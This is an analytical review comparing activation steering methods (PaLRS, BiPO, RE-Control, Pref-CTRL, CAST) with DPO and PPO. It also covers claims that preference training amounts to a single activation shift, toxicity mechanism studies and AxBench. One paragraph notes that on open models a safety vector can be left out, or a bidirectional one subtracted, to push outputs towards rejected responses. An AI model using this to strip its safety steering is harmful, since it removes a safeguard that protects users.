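La Cava and Tagarelli also trained each model with DPO and SimPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and kept the best result, while PaLRS used only 100 pairs. On GSM8K, PaLRS tied with SimPO on Llama 1B and beat both methods on the other models by 2 to 29 percent. On HumanEval, it tied with SimPO on Llama 8B and beat both methods on the other models by 9 to 28 percent. Computing the vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO, but the 25 seconds appear to exclude the grid search.

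These percentages are relative to the other method's score. The steered Mistral scored 53, which was 29 percent higher than the best preference-trained Mistral, so the latter scored about 41, below the untrained model's 45. The training runs were very short. With 10,000 pairs, batches of 256 and a single pass, the optimiser made about 39 updates, and for DPO the learning rate was still warming up during the first 20. With 100 pairs, it made about ten. PaLRS may therefore have beaten models that had hardly begun to learn from the pairs.

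### BiPO: training the vector itself

Some of the differences that PaLRS averages may not affect what the model writes. BiPO, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a vector by gradient descent on preference pairs. For a model with activations of length 4,096, training adjusts only the vector's 4,096 numbers.

The loss resembles DPO's, with the steered model as the policy and the same model without the vector as the reference. Write π_v for the model with v added at one layer. For a preference pair, define

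G(v) = log [π_v(y_c | x) / π(y_c | x)] − log [π_v(y_r | x) / π(y_r | x)],

which is positive if steering favours the chosen response. A loss that trains the vector in both directions is

−log sigmoid(β · G(v)) − log sigmoid(−β · G(−v)).

The first term decreases as adding v shifts the model towards the chosen response, and the second decreases as subtracting v shifts it towards the rejected one. With β = 0.1, if adding v gives G = 10 and subtracting it gives G = −10, each term is 0.31. If both give G = 10, the second term rises to 1.31. Training thus favours a vector whose effect reverses when its sign does, so a user can later steer the model in either direction.

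At generation time BiPO, like PaLRS, adds a fixed vector to the activation at every token (x_new = x + αv), whether the token is part of a greeting or in the middle of a calculation.

### RE-Control and Pref-CTRL: a new push at every token

RE-Control (Kong and colleagues, 2024) computes a separate change to the activations for each token. It trains a small network V, called a value function, to predict the finished response's reward from the final-layer activation. An ordinary reward model first scores complete responses written by the language model. V learns to match that score at a response's last token, and to match its own prediction one token later at every earlier token. Over training, the final score gradually influences V's predictions all the way back to the first token.

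When the model generates a token with activation h, RE-Control starts with a push of u = 0 and repeats the update

u ← u + α · ∇V(h + u),

then adds the final u to h. The gradient ∇V is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest. If V were linear, with V(h) = w·h, the gradient would be w everywhere. A hundred steps with α = 0.5 would then add 50w at every token, which is steering along a fixed direction again. V has two hidden layers, so its gradient can change with the activation.

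This flexibility requires many parameters and a lot of computation. For activations of length 4,096, V has about 34 million parameters, more than many sets of LoRA matrices. By a rough count, a hundred gradient steps through V take as much arithmetic per token as running a 7-billion-parameter language model. RE-Control also still requires a reward model to train V.

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, keep this generation procedure but train V on preference pairs as well. They add two terms to its loss:

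−log sigmoid( V(chosen) − V(rejected) ) + ( V(generated) − V(chosen) )².

Each V takes the activation at the end of a response. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is meant to prevent over-optimisation by keeping the predicted reward for the model's own response close to that for the chosen response.

The researchers tested the method on two frozen models, using SHP (Reddit questions and comments) and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues). For 1,000 prompts per dataset, three language models judged whether each output was better than the response people had preferred. The cells give the win rates in percent, as judged by Llama-3.3-70B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5.1, in that order.

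| Dataset and model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes3-8B | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3-8B | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 |

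Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve comparisons, but only two of the gains exceeded 2 points, both with Vicuna on SHP. Ashrafi and colleagues mark even gains of 0.2 points as statistically significant, but with 1,000 prompts that is a net difference of two prompts, too few to rule out chance. On two datasets not used to train V, Pref-CTRL led by about 2 points.

DPO has a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons Ashrafi and colleagues report, including all four that GPT-5.1 judged, although they conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO. In a test with Hermes3-8B on HH-RLHF, conditional activation steering also did slightly better than Pref-CTRL according to two of the three judges. This earlier method adds a vector only when the input meets a condition. Computing a new change to the activations at every token may therefore add little to simpler steering.

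The comparison between Pref-CTRL and DPO depends on the judge. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, Pref-CTRL received a higher average reward than DPO (−5.29 against −5.59) from UltraRM, the reward model that supplied V's training scores, but all three judges ranked DPO higher. Steering had raised the score it was trained to raise without producing better answers than DPO. More steering does not always increase even the UltraRM reward. For Hermes3-8B on HH-RLHF, the average reward peaked at around 100 steps and fell with more.

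### CAST: small changes at selected attention heads

PaLRS, BiPO and RE-Control change a full activation at a single layer, whereas CAST, by Zhang and colleagues, makes small changes to the outputs of a few attention heads.

To choose the heads, the researchers set one head's output to zero, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the model's preference for the target behaviour changes. The preference weakens if the head supported that behaviour and strengthens if the head worked against it. They first test whole layers this way on 300 inputs, then every head in the most influential layers. CAST usually edits eight heads, which may include both kinds. The researchers also use the measurements to study what DPO changes inside a model.

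If h is a selected head's output at one token, CAST replaces it with

h_new = h + α · m · g(h).

The switch m is 1 at tokens where CAST intervenes and 0 elsewhere. In its simplest form, g(h) is a constant vector. In the other form,

g(h) = B·A·h / √k,

where A and B are thin matrices with a shared inner dimension k, as in LoRA. For instance, take k = 1, let A·h read off the first entry of h, and let B = (0, 2). An output of (3, 1) then receives a push of (0, 6), while (0, 1) receives none. B fixes the direction of the push and A makes its size depend on the current activation.

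Training uses preference pairs and another loss with the same form as DPO's. Minimizing this loss widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the gap without CAST. For summaries, the score is the average log probability per token. For question answering, it is each response token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, averaged over the response.

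For Llama-3-8B, constant vectors at eight heads, with 128 entries each, have 1,024 parameters in total. The smallest version, for film reviews with GPT-2-large, has 256, and the largest, for summaries with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, has 16,384. These counts don't include the work of choosing the heads. For the summaries, the researchers trained 16 heads individually, tested them on 40 posts, and had people review the results before keeping eight.

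The choice of heads affected the results. In a separate experiment on summaries, GPT-J won 54.6 percent of comparisons with heads chosen by zeroing, 45.2 to 50.7 percent with three random choices, and 46.8 percent with the heads whose activations gave the most accurate preference probes. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Because all methods used the same training procedure, this is fairly direct evidence that the heads where a preference is easiest to decode are not always the best place to change it. However, the heads with accurate probes worked better for Llama-3-8B on question answering and for Qwen2.5-14B on film reviews.

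### How CAST compares with DPO, BiPO and LoReFT

Zhang and colleagues compared CAST with DPO, BiPO and LoReFT. LoReFT, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues, learns low-rank changes to a frozen model's activations. In these experiments, it edited four layers at once and used its published training objective.

One test was TL;DR, in which models summarise Reddit posts. For 512 posts, a DeepSeek model compared each summary with a human-written one, judging each pair in both orders. The other test was ConFiQA, in which a model reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. It measures whether the model answers from the passage. If the passage says that Kering owns the football club Arsenal, the right answer is Kering. "Contains" is the percentage of outputs in which the right answer appears anywhere. "Exact" is the percentage that consist of only the right answer.

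| Method | TL;DR, GPT-J (win rate) | TL;DR, LION (win rate) | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B (contains / exact) | ConFiQA, Qwen2-7B (contains / exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 44.43 | 71.39 | 59.42 / 3.71 | 39.26 / 0.15 |
| DPO | 62.11 | 84.67 | 88.92 / 43.99 | 79.30 / 3.86 |
| BiPO | 51.86 | 78.03 | 81.98 / 70.80 | 84.91 / 75.15 |
| LoReFT | 47.07 | 67.48 | 82.96 / 52.05 | 89.94 / 77.25 |
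| CAST, all tokens | 61.72 | 79.10 | 81.93 / 0.00 | 82.96 / 16.31 |
| CAST, prompt only | 52.83 | 82.81 | 82.52 / 64.65 | 66.75 / 24.95 |

With "all tokens", CAST intervenes while the model processes the prompt and while it generates the answer. With "prompt only", CAST intervenes only while the model processes the prompt, though the changed activations still influence the answer. LION is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B.

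On TL;DR with GPT-J, CAST applied at all tokens scored 0.4 points behind DPO, with a 95 percent interval from 3.9 points behind to 3.1 ahead. BiPO improved on the starting model by less than half as much. On LION, CAST at all tokens was 5.6 points behind DPO, and the interval excludes zero. Intervening only on the prompt reduced the gap on LION to 1.9 points but lowered GPT-J's score by about 9 points. Picking the better version for each model after seeing these results would overstate CAST's performance, since a developer has to choose beforehand.

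On ConFiQA, relying on one metric can be misleading. With Llama-3-8B, CAST at all tokens and BiPO both score about 82 percent on "contains", but on "exact" CAST scores zero and BiPO scores 70.8. CAST's outputs can contain the right answer and still fail "exact" because they add a description. In one case, the right answer was "Jane Conrad" and the model wrote "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist." Whether the addition is a fault depends on whether the user wanted only the name.

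The looser metric, "contains", has the opposite problem of accepting wrong answers. It checks only whether the phrase appears, so "Michael Chaves, not David Leitch" counts as correct when the passage names David Leitch. The ranking of methods depends heavily on which metric a study reports. On Llama-3-8B, DPO ranks first by "contains" but next to last among the trained methods by "exact". A fuller evaluation would check whether each output affirms the right answer, and score its length and form separately.

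CAST's best efficiency result came from a task of continuing film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. With 256 parameters, CAST matched DPO's average reward at an estimated KL divergence per token of 0.0166 from the starting model, compared with 0.0183 for DPO. BiPO and LoReFT did not reach that reward at any strength tested. The model was GPT-2-large, which is very small by current standards.

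Zhang and colleagues did not match training data or compute between CAST and DPO. They used DPO models released by other groups, and trained CAST on 240 pairs for ConFiQA, 1,024 for film reviews and 8,192 for TL;DR. The results show that a few thousand parameters can bring a frozen model close to some existing DPO models, but not which method makes better use of the same pairs or how DPO would have done with different training.

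The comparison with LoReFT is also uneven, because the researchers tried eight combinations of layers for it on ConFiQA, but on TL;DR only one for GPT-J and two for LION. LoReFT's low scores on TL;DR may partly reflect this smaller search. CAST's results come from a single training seed, and the intervals above only cover variation between test inputs.

This study and those of PaLRS and Pref-CTRL measure steering against DPO and related methods. None of them included a PPO-trained model as a baseline, so they don't show how steering compares with full RLHF.

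### What a removable change offers and costs

A steering vector is separate from the weights, so a developer can switch it off without keeping a second copy of the model. One frozen model can also use a mathematics vector for one request and a code vector for the next.

Steering can add to preference training as well. Zhang and colleagues took the changes CAST had learned on the starting models and applied them to the DPO models, adjusting only their strength. They also trained new ones directly on the DPO models.

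| Method | TL;DR, GPT-J (win rate) | TL;DR, LION (win rate) | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B (contains / exact) | ConFiQA, Qwen2-7B (contains / exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 62.11 | 84.67 | 88.92 / 43.99 | 79.30 / 3.86 |
| Transferred CAST, all tokens | 68.55 | 85.55 | 88.92 / 47.95 | 89.31 / 39.84 |
| Transferred CAST, prompt only | 65.04 | 87.01 | 90.38 / 39.31 | 83.50 / 39.50 |
| New CAST, all tokens | 63.96 | 82.62 | 88.33 / 57.23 | 83.89 / 8.59 |
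| New CAST, prompt only | 61.82 | 84.67 | 90.53 / 55.52 | 82.28 / 27.49 |

Transferred CAST at all tokens raised GPT-J's win rate by 6.5 points, with an interval of 3.5 to 9.5. On LION, the intervals for both transferred versions include zero. On TL;DR, the transferred changes did better than the new ones in every case, even though the researchers had trained them on different weights. DPO must have left enough of these models' internal structure intact for the old changes to work.

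A third advantage is that a developer can adjust α after training. With DPO, the balance between reward and drift depends on β, and changing it normally requires another training run. On film reviews, adding transferred CAST to the DPO model at α = 0.4 raised the average sentiment reward from 0.86 to about 0.94 and the KL divergence per token from 0.018 to about 0.03. A lower α would have kept the model closer to its starting point but increased the reward less.

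However, α has to be tuned for each model and task. The best values for PaLRS ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Mistral and Llama 1B began to get worse at 0.4 to 0.6, and every model showed signs of oversteering at 1.0. Tuning needs labelled examples and a reliable measure of quality, which reduces the data savings. Ashrafi and colleagues likewise say that their step size and number of steps need careful tuning and may vary between domains.

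Steering also requires access to the activations during generation. Someone who runs an open model can add a vector with a few lines of code and almost no extra computation, whereas RE-Control takes a hundred gradient steps. A customer who can use a model only through a company's text interface usually can't steer it this way. On an open model, anyone who can add a safety vector can also leave it out. If the vector was trained in both directions, as in BiPO, they can subtract it to push the model towards the responses people rejected.

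## Whether ordinary preference training already moves activations along one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER*, a preprint posted in December, that DPO does nearly the same thing as adding a vector, although the steering studies treat the two as competing methods. In their account, DPO shifts a model's activations by almost the same vector on every prompt and leaves the rest of its internal structure largely intact. They conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves rather than what it believes. If they are right about the vector, developers might be able to find it directly and skip the training.

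### The gap between two tokens

The argument starts from the last step of a language model's computation. Let h be the activation that enters the unembedding, and let e_y be the unembedding's vector for token y. The model's score for y is h·e_y, so

log π(y | x) = h·e_y − log Σ exp(h·e_k),

where the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. Now take two candidates for the next token after the same text, a preferred one w and a dispreferred one l. The sum is the same for both and cancels:

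log π(w | x) − log π(l | x) = h·(e_w − e_l).

If each response were a single token, the DPO loss would be −log sigmoid(β[h·(e_w − e_l) − c]), where c is the reference model's gap. Its gradient with respect to h is a negative multiple of e_w − e_l, so moving h along e_w − e_l reduces the loss fastest.

For example, let h = (2, 1.5), e_w = (1, 0) and e_l = (0, 1). The logit gap between tokens w and l is 0.5. Moving h by 0.4 × (1, −1) gives (2.4, 1.1) and raises the gap to 1.3. If w and l are the only options, the probability of w rises from 0.62 to 0.79.

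The identity holds only at the first token where the two responses differ, although Raina and colleagues write it as if it covered whole responses. Earlier tokens are identical and contribute nothing to the gap. After the first differing token, the model processes two different texts, with different activations and a different sum over the vocabulary for each, so the sums no longer cancel. If two 100-token responses diverge at the third token, the identity does not cover the 97 later positions. At each of those, the gradient of a token's log probability with respect to h is e_y minus the average of all the token vectors weighted by the model's probabilities.

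The direction e_w − e_l also depends on the pair of tokens. If one preference pair favours "Paris" over "Lyon" and another favours "Sorry" over "Sure", there is little reason to expect the two directions to be parallel. Raina and colleagues computed the gradient at a grid of points around one hidden state and found that it pointed the same way everywhere. The formula guarantees that result when the two tokens are fixed, but only experiments can show whether different prompts share a direction.

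Training also changes h only indirectly, by updating weights that all prompts share. An update for one pair therefore moves the activations on every other prompt, in ways the formula does not predict. The formula is not specific to DPO either, since supervised fine-tuning and even pretraining push h towards the correct token's vector through the same linear output layer.

### Nearly parallel shifts in LLaMA-2-7B

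For their main measurement, Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on preference pairs from two conversation datasets, keeping the token vectors frozen. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the trained model's. They then averaged these shifts and measured the cosine between each shift and the average. Most cosines fell between 0.92 and 0.96, whereas 100 unrelated shifts would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with their own average. The researchers also broke down the shifts into their main directions, and the second was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first.

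The shifts have a lot in common, but a shift with a cosine of 0.94 to the average still has a component perpendicular to it that is about a third as long as the whole shift. That component could contain everything the model learned about preferences. For example, suppose the shifts on two prompts are (5, 2) and (5, −2). Their average is (5, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.93 with it, even though their second entries are opposite. The shared 5 might be an offset that any fine-tuning on conversations would produce.

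Such an offset is quite likely here because the researchers started from a pretrained model instead of an SFT model. Learning to begin an answer rather than continue the user's text would probably shift the activation at the end of every prompt in much the same way.

Three further training runs would help to separate the offset from the effect of preferences:

- SFT on the chosen responses alone. If it gives the same average shift, the shift does not depend on comparing responses.
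- DPO with the labels "chosen" and "rejected" assigned at random. Any consistent shift that remains cannot come from preferences.
- DPO with every label reversed. To a first approximation, the part due to preferences should change sign while the offset stays the same. If normal training gives (5, 2) and reversed training gives (5, −2), half the difference is (0, 2), the preference part.

Raina and colleagues report none of these, but they did intervene on the activations. Adding a vector to the original model's activations raised the quality of its answers, as judged by a language model, and reduced toxicity. Beyond a moderate strength, the answers drifted away from the prompt. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour.

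The reversal shows that the shift affects the output, but the reversal partly follows from the high cosines. The final-layer activation determines the next-token probabilities, so subtracting a good estimate of the difference between two models at that layer must bring one model's output close to the other's, whatever the training taught. Subtracting the average shift from an SFT run would probably reverse that run's effect too.

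The vector in the first intervention is also harder to interpret because the preprint defines it as e_w − e_l rather than as the average shift. The preprint treats the two as interchangeable without reporting the angle between them. If w comes from the preferred answer to the prompt being tested, adding e_w − e_l favours that answer by construction.

### A constant shift is a list of token bonuses

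Taken literally, a constant shift v at the final layer would be a very limited form of training, because it adds the same bonus v·e_y to the score of each token y in every context. Suppose "Sorry" gets a bonus of 2 and all other tokens get none. The probability of "Sorry" would rise from 1 to 7 percent on one prompt and from 40 to 83 percent on another. The model would refuse selectively only because the original model already leaned towards refusing some requests more than others.

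Raina and colleagues' formula for the change, α(x)·v, keeps the direction v fixed but lets the size of the shift vary by prompt. They cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues in which safety training left harmless inputs almost unchanged and sharply deflected unsafe ones. A shift of varying size fits that result much better than the "universal" shift Raina and colleagues describe elsewhere. A developer who adds a fixed vector would push harmless and unsafe prompts equally far, and so would not reproduce what DPO did.

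### What the measurements say about belief

Raina and colleagues measured the positions of final-layer activations and the quality, truthfulness and toxicity of outputs. They did not test whether DPO changed a belief, meaning an internal state that guides several kinds of behaviour.

The number of directions along which training shifts activations doesn't show whether the model's beliefs changed or it only learned to imitate preferred behavior. If a model represents how harmful a request is along one direction, a shift along that direction could be a change of belief, while a change spread over thousands of directions could still be imitation. Reversing the change by subtracting the difference between two models' activations doesn't distinguish them either, because the same subtraction is possible when one model has learned new facts. Preference training may teach only imitation, but these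 experiments don't support that explanation over a change of belief.

### Toxicity: a shared offset from many small changes

The idea that DPO learns an offset is older than D-STEER. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) less toxic. They focused on the neurons in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron multiplies the incoming activation by a "key" vector, then adds its "value" vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. Some neurons' value vectors make swear words or insults more likely.

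DPO left the toxic neurons in place. Every weight vector in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The many small changes added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the activations that trigger the toxic neurons. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, the model's toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its score of 0.453 before DPO.

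A linear toxicity probe trained on the original model gives a direction that can be subtracted from the model's last layer. Subtracting it lowered the toxicity score to 0.245 without any DPO, a drop 85 percent as large as the one DPO achieved.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on this model and three larger ones. Setting just the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxic direction to their average activations after DPO reproduced only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Changes in 52 to 58 percent of all feed-forward neurons reduced the projection onto the toxic direction, while changes in the rest increased it. These opposing changes largely cancelled, leaving a net reduction.

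They also compared DPO with two ways of editing activations. One subtracts the probe's direction at the last layer. The other slightly adjusts many neurons, depending on whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from that direction. Each cell gives a toxicity score from 0 to 1, followed by the log perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts Wikipedia text. Lower is better for both.

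| Model | Unchanged | Probe direction subtracted | Many neurons edited | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 3.08 | 0.310 / 3.19 | 0.203 / 3.08 | 0.210 / 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 1.94 | 0.335 / 2.72 | 0.241 / 1.96 | 0.241 / 2.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 4.61 | 0.260 / 5.52 | 0.216 / 4.56 | 0.245 / 5.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 1.76 | 0.350 / 2.23 | 0.125 / 1.77 | 0.191 / 2.01 |

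Subtracting one vector achieved between 50 and 94 percent of DPO's reduction in toxicity, but gave worse perplexity than DPO on all four models. Toxicity is also a favourable case for a vector, because the tokens closest to the probe's direction are mostly swear words. Subtracting that direction at the last layer therefore works much like penalising a list of words.

At the mildest of the three settings that Yang and colleagues report, editing many neurons matched or beat DPO on toxicity. It did worse than DPO on another measure of language quality, the overlap between the model's text and real Wikipedia continuations. Neuron editing and adding a single direction to the activations both use the same probe to set the direction of the change. A single direction can therefore describe a change in behaviour even when adding that direction to the activations is a poor way to produce the change.

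### Which layers change

Raina and colleagues found that the shift became most nearly one-dimensional in layers 22 to 30 of 32. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, instead found the largest effects in the middle of the network. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time, on 80 preference pairs, and measured how much this widened the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A regression of this gain on the size of each layer's shift gave a non-zero weight to only layer 8 of 16.

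Both findings could be correct. Copying activations shows where a change influences the output, and a shift that enters the residual stream halfway through the model can stay there until the last layer. But Chaudhury's evidence that alignment is a simple push along a few directions is weak. The regression weight for layer 8 is negative, so larger shifts there went with smaller gains. In another test, the four main directions at layer 9 reproduced the full effect. But those directions summarise the tuned model's activations rather than the difference between the two models, so they may mostly carry content that both models share.

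It is also unclear how much preference training contributed. The paper says supervised fine-tuning produced the Instruct model, yet one of its graphs labels the same model "DPO". Comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effect of every training stage in between.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAST, compared a starting model with a DPO version of it. They used Llama-3-8B and 300 ConFiQA questions, where the right answer is the one in the supplied passage. They zeroed each of the 32 attention layers in turn, as they did when choosing CAST's heads, to measure whether the layer normally raises the logit margin of the right answer over a competing one (supporting the target) or lowers it (opposing the target).

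Before DPO, on 283 of the 300 questions, at least one layer raised the margin by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. When asked who owns Arsenal, the starting model correctly answered "Kering" even though layer 1 lowered the margin by 6.8.

The absolute change in a layer's effect after DPO, averaged over every layer and question, was 1.00 margin unit, with a 95 percent interval from 0.97 to 1.04. This average includes changes that cancel out in a layer's mean. The mean effect changed sign in 8 of the 32 layers. After DPO, 11 layers still opposed the target on average, and for 8 of them the interval was entirely below zero.

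These results count against the most literal version of D-STEER's claim. A constant vector added after the last layer should leave the layers' effects almost unchanged, because each effect is the difference between two runs and the vector would be present in both. On this model and task, DPO did something else or something more. A vector added at an early layer is harder to rule out, since later layers would receive different activations and might respond differently. Researchers could test this by adding DPO's average shift to an early layer of the starting model and checking whether the effects of the same eight layers change sign.

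Zhang and colleagues' comparison also has no SFT control, so some of the reorganisation might result from further training of any kind. Their finding is compatible with the near-parallel shifts in LLaMA-2-7B, because the final activation is the sum of what all the layers add. Suppose three layers add 3, −1 and 2 along some direction, for a total of 4. If training changes these to 2, −2 and 6, the total rises to 6 even though the first layer adds less and the second subtracts more.

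### Evidence on PPO

Most of this evidence concerns DPO, while classic RLHF uses PPO, but D-STEER's algebra applies to both in essentially the same way. At the start of an update on a sampled token y with advantage A, PPO pushes h along A times the difference between e_y and the average token vector. So if a linear output layer made DPO superficial, it would make PPO superficial too.

The probe accuracies that Sinha and colleagues measured provide an indirect test of whether preference training adds a constant vector to activations. Their probes classify the difference between the activations for a chosen and a rejected response. A constant vector added to both cancels in that difference, so it cannot change the accuracy. PPO left the accuracy almost unchanged, which is consistent with adding a constant vector, but PPO may also have changed the models very little. DPO lowered the accuracy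 on Llama and Qwen, which adding a constant vector at the probed layer could not do.

Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders, networks that learn one set of features for two models but give each feature a separate direction in each model. Comparing the two directions shows whether training has rotated a feature. Most of the starting model's features survived all six algorithms. PPO largely preserved their geometry, while DPO rotated more of them, whereas a constant offset would not rotate any.

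In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found larger changes from PPO than from DPO. They compared four pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using two pairs to measure the effect of GRPO, one for PPO and one for DPO. They estimated how much each connection between a model's components matters by approximating how the loss would change without it. On GSM8K, using the longest excerpts of the models' answers, PPO increased the average strength of the connections by 20 percent, while DPO reduced it by 1 percent. Both methods made the models rely less on a few very strong connections.

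Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from sampling. PPO and GRPO train a model on responses it has just written, which may activate little-used connections, while DPO uses stored pairs of responses. But the PPO and DPO models started from different base models and learned from different data, and the PPO reward scored steps in mathematical solutions rather than human preferences. With only one pair of models for each algorithm, the comparison can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

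Neither study measured whether PPO shifts activations in parallel across prompts. Raina and colleagues made that measurement for DPO, and it is the central evidence for the one-direction claim, but it is still missing for classic RLHF.

### What follows for replacing preference training

Computing D-STEER's average shift requires a model that DPO has already trained, so the shift can't replace DPO. It could be used to undo the training, or to reproduce part of its effect in the original model with a removable vector. A replacement for DPO would have to find the vector from the preference pairs alone, as PaLRS is designed to do. A small experiment would be to compute the PaLRS vector and DPO's average shift from the same model and preference pairs, then measure the angle between them. Adding each vector separately to the starting model's activations would show how much of DPO's improvement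 on new prompts it reproduces.

*Many Biases, One Circuit*, a 2026 mechanistic study, surveys related work in which fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects abilities that the starting model already has, which helps explain why a vector can be as effective as it is. The study cites Gupta and Gupta's finding that both SFT and DPO largely reuse existing machinery when they make a model rely more on the supplied text. This reuse is therefore not unique to preference training, and it doesn't imply that one vector is enough to direct the machinery.

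A vector will capture more of the desired change when more of that change is common to all prompts. Avoiding swear words requires nearly the same change for every prompt, and one direction achieved most of DPO's effect on three of Yang and colleagues' four models. The change needed to write a good summary depends more on the text being summarized. On Reddit summaries with GPT-J, BiPO's fixed vector achieved less than half of DPO's improvement, even though BiPO had trained the vector for that purpose.

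## What a fixed direction can express compared with a reward model

Some preferences require opposite changes on different prompts. For example, people may want a short answer to a factual question but a long one when they ask for a tutorial. A fixed direction can fail to express this preference no matter how much data we compute it from.

Suppose the activation at the end of a response has two entries. The first is 1 if the prompt asks for a tutorial and −1 if it asks a factual question. The second is 1 if the response is long and −1 if it is short. For a factual question, the chosen response is short, (−1, −1), and the rejected one is long, (−1, 1), so chosen minus rejected is (0, −2). For a tutorial, the chosen response is long, (1, 1), and the rejected one is short, (1, −1), so the difference is (0, 2).

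Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so c cancels when their scores are subtracted. A direction w = (w₁, w₂) produces a score gap of −2w₂ for factual questions and 2w₂ for tutorials, so it cannot rank both kinds of pair correctly. If 70 percent of the prompts are factual questions, no direction can rank more than 70 percent of the pairs correctly. The difference of means is (0, −0.8), and adding it to the activations would shorten the tutorials as well as the factual answers.

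A reward model can learn the interaction. With two hidden units, its head could compute

max(0, c + l) + max(0, −c − l),

which is 2 when the length suits the request and 0 when it doesn't. A standard reward model with a linear head can learn such a quantity in the layers below.

A direction also works if the frozen model has already computed the interaction. Say the activation has a third entry, c × l. The direction (0, 0, 1) then ranks every pair correctly. But even if a model represents c and l along separate directions, it must also compute their product and store it along another direction for this to work, which it may do at some layers and not at others.

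Even then, the direction may only detect that the length suits the request, and adding it won't necessarily make the model choose the right length. A more direct solution is to vary the push along the length direction with context. In CAST's adaptive form, A could measure c and B could point along l, so the push would be (0, c), which would make tutorials longer and answers to factual questions shorter.

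In general, a fixed direction gives each feature the same weight on every prompt. It can add up separate qualities, but it can express an exception only if the chosen layer already represents that exception as a feature. For example, agreement with the user is welcome only when the user is right, so the layer would need a feature for agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### AxBench and the methods that followed

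*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it. The model under test, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B, wrote another 72 by answering other instructions normally.

The researchers then steered each model while it answered ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. Wu and colleagues chose each concept's steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table's steering scores are averages over two layers. Detection measures how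 well each method recognises the concept in existing text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

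The linear probe detects concepts as well as any method but is almost useless for steering, so the gap between decoding and control seen in CAST's heads can be very wide. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.91.

The difference-of-means vector may have been at an unfair disadvantage. Its positive and negative examples answered different instructions and came from different models, so the vector also contained differences in topic and writing style. Prompting had an advantage because the instruction "mention this concept" is easy to write. A preference that people recognise but cannot describe would be harder to put in a prompt.

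Later work narrowed the gap, partly by training vectors differently. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector by preference optimisation. On larger models, a single vector did better than LoRA or LoReFT, though a wider search over settings might have helped those two methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoder latents come close to AxBench's LoRA score when they are selected using labelled data.

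The fine-tuning baselines also had room to improve. On Gemma-2-2B, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA, far above AxBench's 0.64, and 0.867 for a "shift adapter", which, as its name suggests, learns a shift. The difference between the two methods is 0.047, with a 95 percent interval from 0.021 to 0.072. Both scores exceed AxBench's 0.71 for prompting on the same model, but they come from a separate experiment. Prompting's score on the 9B model has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) obtained 1.079 in a new run.

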